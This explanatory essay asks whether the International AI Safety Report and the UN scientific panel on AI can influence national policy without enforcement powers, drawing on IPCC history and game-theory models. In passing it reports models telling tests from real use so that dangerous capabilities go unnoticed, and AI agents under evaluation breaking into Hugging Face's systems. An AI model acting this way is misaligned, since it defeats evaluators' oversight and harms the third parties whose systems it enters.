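# Can shared scientific reports on AI safety shape national policy without enforcement powers?

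## What the AI reports are, and what it means for one to shape policy

A scientific assessment is a report in which a group of experts gathers and weighs existing research on a question for decision-makers. Governments have ordered such assessments for decades, on subjects including the ozone layer, fish stocks and the causes of cancer. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Since 2023, governments have set up two international efforts to assess research on artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a series of publications led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

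Both cover AI safety, the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Neither has enforcement powers, meaning the power to penalize a state or company that does not comply, for example with a fine, a trade ban or a loss of rights. People disagree about whether their work can still change what countries do, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as change.

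### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the summit's second day, the UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the countries present would support an independent report on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. It had commissioned Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, to chair the work. The participants were the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China. Bengio's group would summarise the best existing research, without producing new findings or making recommendations on policy or regulation. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the IPCC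 had inspired the idea.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published in February, sets out the rules of procedure. The Chair makes the final decision on the scope, the writers, and the content, down to the wording. Each participating government nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. A member who still disagrees with the near-final text can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot block publication.

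An interim version came out on 17 May 2024, with advice from a panel that included representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, according to the UK government (2024). The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a press release carried by PR Newswire, says the writers added shorter "Key Updates" because the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report. The first update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The Australian government republished them as *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025).

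The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), dates from February 2026 and still appears to be the latest publication in the series in late 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Specialists in each subject read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over the content and adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

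Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), nominated members of the advisory panel for this edition. The United States, which attended the Bletchley summit, is not on the published list and declined to endorse the edition. Endorsement here means that a government publicly associates itself with a report, which creates no duty to act on it. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the edition.

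Britain still handles much of the logistics. Staff from its AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat together. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose "a suitable long-term international home".

The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well as misuse and malfunction. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is worth more in this area because uncertainty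 is high, and that a narrower text would complement the work of the UN panel. Because of this narrower scope, the 2026 Safety Report is more likely to influence a rule on testing the most capable models than, for example, a 2027 privacy law.

The writers want to help governments with a problem they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early on weak evidence may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

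### The UN panel

The UN panel has a more formal origin. UN member states promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly then set it up on 26 August 2025 by adopting, without a vote, Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not join, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 names after an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The members' term runs from February 2026 to February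 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The same person leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel. This probably helps the two groups divide the work sensibly. It also means agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two bodies with no one in common.

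The resolution calls for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it describes evidence and options without recommending a policy. The panel may also issue thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single issues, when it considers them necessary. Its remit is much wider than the Safety Report's, covering the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, but it excludes military uses. The panel's co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created. They may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

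The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first product, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. The panel also describes a problem very close to the evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

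The first thematic brief arrived sooner. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced an assessment of an incident from that summer in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel took about two months to produce the paper, which is fast for a scientific assessment.

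UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, but member states have some influence over the panel. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue its terms of reference, and the panel is funded from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions by states, companies and foundations.

### Two meanings of "without enforcement"

The UN panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the Global Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement role either. The Safety Report's founding rules limit it in a similar way. Neither the panel's mandate nor the report's includes a right to inspect a company's systems, demand its internal records or order a test. Governments do not have to reply to findings or act on them.

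A treaty or a national law can give force to a report's findings even if the report itself has no powers. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues found that AI models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A European regulator could in principle draw on that finding under the European Union's AI Act, a binding law backed by fines, when judging whether a developer had tested a model properly. In a country with no comparable law, a developer could ignore the finding without legal penalty.

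AI policy in late 2026 is somewhere between these two situations. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legally required. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports an example of each approach. At the White House, six American companies had signed an accord with no formal enforcement mechanism, while Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considered the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

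There is less at the international level. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for a new body to oversee standards for containing advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities. In November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they get access to markets. This is still only a proposal, but it would be a full enforcement power because a company that refused would lose sales.

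The distinction affects how much we can learn from the history of other assessments. If a country acted on a report's scientific finding because a treaty obliged it to, that is evidence that a report can matter without enforcement powers of its own, but much weaker evidence that it can matter when no other body has them either.

### Five levels of influence

"Shaping policy" can mean anything from a line in a minister's speech to a change in how a company builds its products. The table separates five levels, and its last column gives a hypothetical example of each, based on the finding about tests.

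| Level | What happens | How it could look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | A government cites the report | A minister quotes the finding in a speech |
| 2. Agenda | The problem enters the government's agenda | A parliamentary committee opens an inquiry into the reliability of safety tests |
| 3. Terms and measures | A government adopts the report's terms or measures | A national testing institute adopts the report's definition of the problem and starts measuring it |
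| 4. Rule | A government adopts a rule | A law obliges developers to check for the problem before release |
| 5. Conduct | Companies or agencies behave differently | Developers redesign their tests and hold back models that fail them |

At the agenda level, a report influences which problems governments take up, as distinct from what they decide about them. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. A report can strongly influence the agenda without affecting any rule.

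Adopting terms is perhaps the level that best suits a report without recommendations. In its September brief, the UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. A government can adopt that definition without accepting any particular policy. If several governments do so, their tests and rules become easier to compare. Officials use the word interoperability for the degree to which other countries can use or recognise one country's terms, tests and rules. Interoperability is on the Global Dialogue's list of topics, and Guterres asked in Barbados for "comparable assessments and common terminology", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

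A case does not have to pass through the levels in order. Companies can change their conduct without a rule in place. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and that most such efforts were voluntary. A legislature can also pass a rule that nobody follows. Endorsement belongs at the citation level. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but neither foreword commits a government to a new rule.

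Evidence is also harder to get for more consequential effects. A researcher can count citations with a search engine, but to show that a report changed how a company tests its models, they would need to know how the company tested before and why it changed.

### Why a citation does not prove influence

A report has shaped a policy only if the policy's content, wording or timing would have been different without it. No one can directly observe what the government would have done without the report, and a citation is only weak evidence that the report made a difference.

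Suppose that a British minister in 2025 cites the Safety Report as a reason for the government to test AI models before their release. The minister may well have read the report, but Britain founded its AI Safety Institute to test such models in November 2023, half a year before even the interim version appeared. The institute then hosted the report's secretariat, so the policy helped to produce the report. Without the report, the minister would very likely have defended the same policy with other evidence.

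The problem is wider than one institute. The governments at Bletchley had already named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI in their joint declaration before Bengio's group had written anything, so governments must already have planned to give those risks some of the attention they later received. Competing causes also make a report's influence hard to identify. If a country tightens its rules on AI agents in 2027, the reason could be the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the scientists' open letter, or the break-in itself, which officials could read about in the newspapers.

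Counting citations can also understate a report's influence, because it misses ideas that officials borrow without naming the source. A government that has publicly distanced itself from a report may have a reason not to name it.

Some evidence comes closer to showing what policy would have been without a report. If a law repeats an unusual term or threshold from a report, coincidence is a less likely explanation than if the two share only a general concern about safety. Drafts from before and after publication can show what officials changed. Interviews with the people who wrote a rule help, although those people may overstate how much they relied on science. Researchers can also run an experiment, giving evidence to randomly chosen officials and withholding it from others. The second group shows what officials do without the evidence, though usually on a survey answer or a small decision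 rather than a national law.

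## Why the reports give no recommendations, and who controls their wording

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel recommends specific laws. Both follow a rule that the IPCC made familiar. If the Safety Report did recommend specific laws, a researcher could start to measure its influence by counting the governments that passed them.

### The rule in each body's own words

The IPCC (2010) describes its goal as "to provide policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information" on climate change. Its reports address questions that governments have to decide, but leave the decision open. The IPCC's governing principles (1998) are slightly stricter. Its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they may need to cover facts that bear on particular policies.

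The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". The UN General Assembly asked the UN panel for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, using almost the same words as the IPCC.

In 1988 the UN asked the IPCC for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", according to the position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). During the IPCC's first round of work, governments used one of its working groups to debate policy alternatives. Several developing countries objected, partly because participants from richer countries outnumbered their own. In 1990 governments set up a separate committee to negotiate what became the UN climate convention, and the IPCC increasingly defined itself as a scientific body. The IPCC's rule against recommendations therefore owes much to a dispute over who should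 make decisions, as well as to ideas about good science.

### Four reasons for the rule

The reports give no recommendations partly because this lets states with opposed policies take part. China, the European Union, India and Saudi Arabia all nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. If the report had called for licensing every frontier model, each of them would have had to accept or reject the idea before it could comfortably support the report. Without recommendations, they can disagree about licensing and still agree that models are getting better at cyberattacks.

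However, the rule does not guarantee participation. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States voted no even though the panel cannot prescribe policy and has two American members.

The rule also keeps experts to claims they can defend. A computer scientist can defend a measurement of how often a model finds software flaws, but whether the model's developer should need a licence also depends on costs, existing law and the regulator's skills. This reason is weaker for a group that includes specialists in law, economics and policy, as both AI bodies do. But even those specialists would have to go beyond the evidence to make a confident recommendation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counted more than 40 types of governance instrument,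 from binding laws to company codes, and concluded that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin".

Some choices also cannot be settled by evidence. Suppose a new model would help doctors diagnose rare diseases but also help criminals break into hospital computer systems. Researchers can estimate both effects, but they cannot measure how much medical benefit a country should give up for a lower risk of attack. The non-prescriptive rule leaves that choice to governments, which have to answer for it. This is a good argument for the rule in a democracy, where voters can remove a minister but not a member of a scientific panel. It is less convincing for participating governments that do not face competitive elections.

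Finally, findings can outlast a change of government. Bommasani contrasts what two American vice presidents said at the AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, while in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. A recommendation written for the Biden administration would have been of little use to the Trump administration, but the latter could still use a finding about how models behave in tests, for example to protect its own computer networks. The United States still declined to endorse the 2026 edition, so neutral wording was not enough to keep its public support. We cannot know whether a report with recommendations would have done worse.

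The rule applies only to the reports, so other people can still draw conclusions from them. When the UN panel published its preliminary report, António Guterres said, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Bengio sometimes switches roles within a single conversation. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about that year's Safety Report, he argued for an international agreement as a researcher rather than as the report's chair. Readers may not separate the two roles, so if advocacy makes people trust scientists less, his statements could reduce trust in the report even though it recommends nothing.

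### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six randomly assigned versions of a statement by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest version only reported information, while the strongest called for a specific policy.

Readers rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including the one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. No version detectably changed trust in climate scientists as a group. One interpretation is that people care more about which policy a scientist supports than about whether he supports one. But each version had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed small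 losses of trust.

Floyd Zhang (2023) found a much larger negative effect in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Zhang told a random share of more than 4,000 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, then measured their trust in the journal. He also offered them articles on COVID-19 and recorded whether they asked for ones from *Nature*.

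Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and requested its articles on vaccines substantially less often. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

Zhang's result probably overstates how much credibility the Safety Report would lose by making a modest recommendation, because recommending that companies report AI accidents is much less partisan than endorsing a presidential candidate. Kotcher's experiment may understate the loss, because it tested a single scientist rather than an assessment body that speaks for many. Neither study included government officials. Together they suggest that the loss depends on the policy and the audience, which is a better argument for caution on divisive questions than for a ban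 on all recommendations.

### Can an assessment be neutral?

Scientists can also help policymakers without recommending a policy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished several roles for scientists who advise governments, including the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the decision to a preferred option, and the honest broker, who sets out a range of options and lets the decision-maker choose. An advocate might argue for compulsory safety tests for AI agents before release. A broker would compare the likely effects of compulsory tests, stricter liability for damage, voluntary standards and no new rule.

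Pielke also warned against "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present a policy they prefer as if the evidence required it. A ban on recommendations does not prevent this, because writers can still favour a policy through the evidence they select. The ban also does not make the writers honest brokers. A report could comply with it by describing risks in detail and omitting the possible responses, which would give a minister nothing to choose from. The Safety Report does better, with long chapters on ways to manage risks.

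Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, developed a more detailed model with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they compared assessors to mapmakers. The assessors first work with governments and affected groups to identify the goals and values in dispute. They then map several paths to those goals, with the costs, side effects and added benefits of each. Policymakers compare the paths and may change their goals as a result. A government that wants rapid AI adoption and very low cyber risk might find every path to both expensive, and accept slower adoption.

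The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown doubt that assessors can leave so much to governments. Their 2017 chapter, *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, starts from the fact that any scientific conclusion may be wrong. How much evidence a scientist should require depends partly on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Scientists make judgments like this throughout their work, for example when they choose a question, a model or a cut-off point. There are too many for assessors to list them all and hand them to a minister, and the choice of what to include in a report already steers the policymakers who read it.

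The IPCC's history supports part of this objection. In its 2001 report, authors used coloured bars, later called the "burning embers", to show how risks grow as temperatures rise. They wanted governments to judge for themselves which level of warming was dangerous. A US government reviewer said that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgment came close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram placed the danger too high on the temperature scale. For the next report, a German reviewer wanted the authors to engage more with the proposed limit of 2°C. The authors could not have satisfied all of them, because the reviewers disagreed about where science ends and policy begins.

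A later dispute concerned bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report depended on using it on a large scale, although it was mostly unproven. Critics argued that these scenarios made climate targets look achievable without deep near-term cuts in emissions. The technology has since appeared in national plans. Governments might have taken it up anyway, but its place in the scenarios probably made it look more established.

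The AI reports have the same problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with softer measures such as voluntary commitments. It also called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". A government that opposes binding AI law or a larger UN role could reasonably read both statements as advice, even though neither tells governments what to do.

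In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critic asks why the panel stressed the inadequacy of largely untested governance frameworks rather than building on regulations already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. The critic argues that this emphasis hides the value of existing regulation and could push states toward hasty, discretionary measures.

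These objections count more against calling the reports "neutral" than against calling them "non-prescriptive". Any report draws attention to some problems and away from others, as the Safety Report did when it dropped privacy and bias from its 2026 edition. It can still leave open what a government should do about the problems it covers. Who decides the emphasis therefore matters a great deal.

### Who controls the wording

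The three bodies give control over the text to different people.

| Body | Who decides the final wording | How disagreement appears | Time between main reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments for the summary, line by line; scientists for the chapters | Standard terms for uncertainty; differing views on record if requested | Six to seven years |
| Safety Report | The Chair, with comments from national nominees | A description of the dispute; a note for remaining dissent | About one year, plus updates |
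| UN panel | The 40 members | Broad agreement, with no duty to endorse every point | One year, plus briefs |

The IPCC requires government approval before it publishes a report's summary for policymakers. All participating governments, typically more than 120, must agree to the summary word by word and by consensus, according to the IPCC. By then the text has been through two rounds of review. For the 2007 report, 450 lead authors and 800 contributing authors dealt with more than 90,000 comments from over 2,500 experts.

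Government approval of the wording mainly helps the findings gain acceptance. When a government has agreed to every sentence of a summary, its diplomats will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations. The governments that sponsor the Safety Report have not agreed to its text in this way. According to the UK government, their nominees share and promote the findings at home, but a minister can still say that the text belongs to Bengio and his writers.

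Government approval makes the reports less candid, because each government can press for weaker wording. In 2014, when governments met to approve an IPCC summary, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the dotted lines that marked temperature targets in the burning embers figure, to make the figure look scientifically neutral. With the lines, readers could have seen how much risk came with each target.

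Some of the IPCC's caution comes from scientists rather than governments. The 2007 report left the more extreme and uncertain projections out of its figures for sea-level rise. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that this did policymakers a disservice, because officials who protect coastal cities need to know about unlikely disasters. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) looked at a range of IPCC projections and found that scientists tended toward "the side of least drama". Independent writers can have the same tendency, especially when they need to agree with each other.

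The Safety Report's procedures reduce that pressure. Under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice on procedures, contributors should work toward consensus, but the text should explain where and why experts disagree. The Chair can therefore publish an uncomfortable finding over a nominee's objections, which makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgment.

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI share responsibility for the wording of its report. The panel claims full discretion over the report and describes its content as a "broad consensus" in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This makes it easier for experts from rival countries to sign the same text, but it also prevents readers from seeing which member doubts which finding.

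Governments disagreed about this independence when they negotiated the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution does not specify how the panel should adopt its working rules. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides them.

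Panel members who are independent of governments can still have ties to companies. Oweke notes that four of the 40 hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. These four know how developers work, which outsiders often cannot find out, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise between the two systems. Experts would draft the annual report, and an advisory council could amend it by a two-thirds majority. The council would then try to approve the report by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. The initiative wanted political support for the report without letting a single objector block it. This process would have added another round of negotiation every year.

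A long procedure is a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and the equivalent body for biodiversity needs about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN panel has to report annually. Its preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times longer between two annual reports. Over a six-year cycle, they would become more than a thousand times longer even at the slower rate, so a report would be badly out of date long before the next one appeared.

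The AI reports save time partly by checking less. Oweke warns that the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Safety Report accepts sources that have not been peer reviewed, meaning checked by other researchers before a journal publishes them. Bommasani explains that its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limits. Using such sources is reasonable when the newest evidence appears in company reports and unreviewed papers, but it raises the risk that a later study will overturn a finding.

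Bommasani also separates three jobs that people often confuse: producing evidence, bringing it together, and forming a consensus among scientists. He considers the Safety Report the best available example of bringing evidence together and thinks it should not attempt to form a consensus. The report already takes more than a hundred people many months to write, and seeking consensus would add work like the repeated meetings in which IPCC authors argue out their disagreements. Writing before the UN panel began work, he found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. Where experts still disagree, a government can choose the ones who support what it already wanted to do.

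### The evidence dilemma

Even a fast report can arrive too early or too late to help with a decision. Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. This creates the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a new kind of AI agent will cause $100 billion of damage, and a testing rule costing $2 billion would cut that chance to 5%. The rule would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, so it would be worth adopting even though the disaster will probably never happen. An official who insisted on proof would reject it. But if the rule had no effect on the risk, the country would lose $2 billion and might be slower to adopt something better. In practice, officials do not have reliable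 numbers for either the risk or the rule's effect on it.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence can itself be harmful. They value evidence, but they think a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to release. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record to study. The three researchers also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

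That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. It does not show that any particular demand for evidence is insincere, since some early rules would be useless or harmful. Casper and his co-authors partly address this problem by first proposing 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Such rules mostly require companies to provide information, so a mistake in them would do less harm than a mistaken ban on a type of model.

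Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They want scientific understanding to inform AI policy, and policy to help produce evidence faster. They favour testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

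The two groups therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, and Casper and Bommasani both helped write the 2026 Safety Report. If governments adopted the groups' shared proposals, later editions would have better evidence. For example, if a law required developers to report incidents, the Safety Report's writers could estimate how often agents escape their controls instead of relying on the cases that companies choose to disclose.

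The groups differ more over what to do until that evidence arrives. Bommasani accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but thinks it is better to pursue both aggressively. Casper and his co-authors worry more about what happens in the meantime. Reporting rules will not help much with a model that a company plans to release next month. Someone has to decide whether the existing evidence is enough to delay it, and a report that makes no recommendations leaves that decision to governments. The UN panel came closer to taking a side in September 2026, when it appealed to precaution in its brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

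## Theory: when information alone can change what states do

A report that leaves every decision to governments can change policy only by changing what a government wants to do or what it expects other governments to do. Whether that happens depends partly on who benefits from a safeguard. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the dangers of powerful AI as global externalities, meaning harms that fall partly on people outside the country that could prevent them. For example, a model from one country could help criminals attack hospitals in another. The paper adds that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it.

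Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when information helps with this kind of problem.

### Twenty countries and one safeguard

Suppose twenty countries can each adopt a safeguard, such as compulsory testing of AI models before release. Each adoption costs the adopter 10 units of money and spares every country, including the adopter, a loss of b. No country can force another to act, and each considers only its own costs and benefits.

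If b is 3, a country that adopts the safeguard loses 10 and gains 3, so it doesn't adopt, and neither do the other nineteen. Yet each adoption would give every country 3, so if all twenty adopted, each would gain 60 and lose only 10. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because each country does better by leaving the work to the others, even though all would be better off if all acted.

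Now suppose a scientific report shows that the harm is twice as large as governments thought, so b is 6. The adopter's own benefit is still less than 10, so no government acts, even if every government believes the report and quotes it.

| Estimated b | Adopter's own gain, minus the cost | Gain to all twenty, minus the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | 50 | Nobody acts |
| 6 | −4 | 110 | Nobody acts |
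| 12 | 2 | 230 | Each country acts alone |

With a benefit of 12, each country gains by acting, whatever the others do. Under these assumptions, a report changes policy only if it raises a country's estimate of its own benefit above its own cost. An estimate of the damage to Brazilian banks should therefore matter more to Brazil's finance ministry than one of the damage to the whole world. A report can also lower the cost. If it described a way of testing models that cost 5 instead of 10, an estimated benefit of 6 would be enough.

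This theory predicts that governments will respond to a report by adopting measures whose benefits at home justify the expense, and little else. It would count against the theory if, soon after a report, several governments took expensive measures that mainly helped foreigners, and no treaty or outside pressure explained why.

### When all twenty must act

The outlook is better if the safeguard brings no benefit until every country adopts it. Suppose a disaster would cost each country 100, and only adoption by all twenty can prevent it. This might be true of an AI system that could copy itself across borders, since one careless country could release it.

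Each country will act if it expects the other nineteen to act, because it pays 10 to avoid a loss of 100. If it expects even one of them not to, it will do nothing, because it would pay 10 and suffer the disaster anyway. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which everybody acts and one in which nobody does. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on, where each driver mainly needs to know what the others will do.

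In this situation, a shared report could matter a great deal without enforcement powers. Each government needs to know that the disaster is possible, that all twenty countries must act, and that the other governments know this too. If twenty intelligence services reached the same conclusion in secret, no government could rely on the others to act. A public report that all twenty governments have read gives each one a reason to expect the rest to act. This is probably the best theoretical argument for one international report over twenty national ones.

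The economist Scott Barrett developed the underlying argument for climate policy in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). He modelled countries that choose how far to cut emissions and face a disaster if their total cut falls short of a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold, and the disaster is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, a treaty needs no penalties to enforce it, because a country that did less than its share would trigger the disaster and hurt itself.

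In Barrett's account, a treaty coordinates countries. A report is weaker because it can establish what countries need to do but does not commit them to doing it, so a government that suspects a rival will not act may still wait. A report would therefore work best alongside talks, and the UN panel does at least present its findings at a meeting of governments.

The disaster also has to be bad enough for each country separately. Suppose it would cost each country only 5, and each adoption also spares every country an everyday loss of 3. If all twenty act, each one gains 65 for a cost of 10. But a country that drops out saves 10 and loses only 8, so the agreement fails. Similarly, in a twenty-country calculation with Barrett's model, avoiding the disaster is worthwhile for the group once it would cost each country 50, but countries do so voluntarily only once it would cost each of them about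 420. The thresholds differ because each country ignores the everyday benefits its own effort brings to the others.

If only fifteen of the twenty countries had to contribute, each would like to be one of the five that don't, so governments would have to agree on who contributes before they could coordinate.

### When nobody knows how many must act

So far the governments have known exactly how many of them must act. Suppose instead that the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. One more adopter then raises the chance of preventing the disaster by 5 percentage points. Since the disaster would cost the adopter 100, that improvement is worth 5 to it, which is less than the cost of 10. No government acts, although each adoption would be worth 100 to the group.

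Starting from full agreement does not help. Even with nineteen other countries acting, the twentieth would gain only 5 by acting too, so it would leave, and the others would have the same reason to leave. This is again a prisoners' dilemma, although the disaster is as bad as before and every government may understand the science perfectly.

A report could help by reducing this uncertainty, but only if it reduces it enough. When the number needed is equally likely to be any of k values, one more adopter within that range gains 100/k, which is more than 10 only if k is less than 10. Narrowing the range from 1–20 to 5–20 would be real scientific progress but would change nothing, because an extra adopter would gain only 6.25. If scientists narrowed it to 16–20, an extra adopter would gain 20, and all twenty countries would have reason to keep acting, provided they expected the others to do so.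 Barrett's theory therefore predicts a sharp dividing line between success and failure, and laboratory experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg strongly support this prediction.

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster matters much less than uncertainty about where it begins. If each country is equally likely to lose 20 or 180, the average loss is still 100, and a country that decides by averages behaves as it did before. Assessment bodies may therefore do more for cooperation by studying where the danger begins than by studying how bad it would be. An honest report could also make cooperation harder, because governments that believed in an exact danger line would lose a reason to respect it if scientists showed that nobody knew where it was.

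Researchers have not found such a line for AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals, most of which would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), a ten-thousandfold difference. Their proponents meant these limits to trigger closer oversight and did not claim that disaster begins there. But the spread suggests that governments do not yet have an obvious number to coordinate on. Any number would also become outdated as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. One proposal would revise the limit as often as every couple of months.

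### Can better information make cooperation worse?

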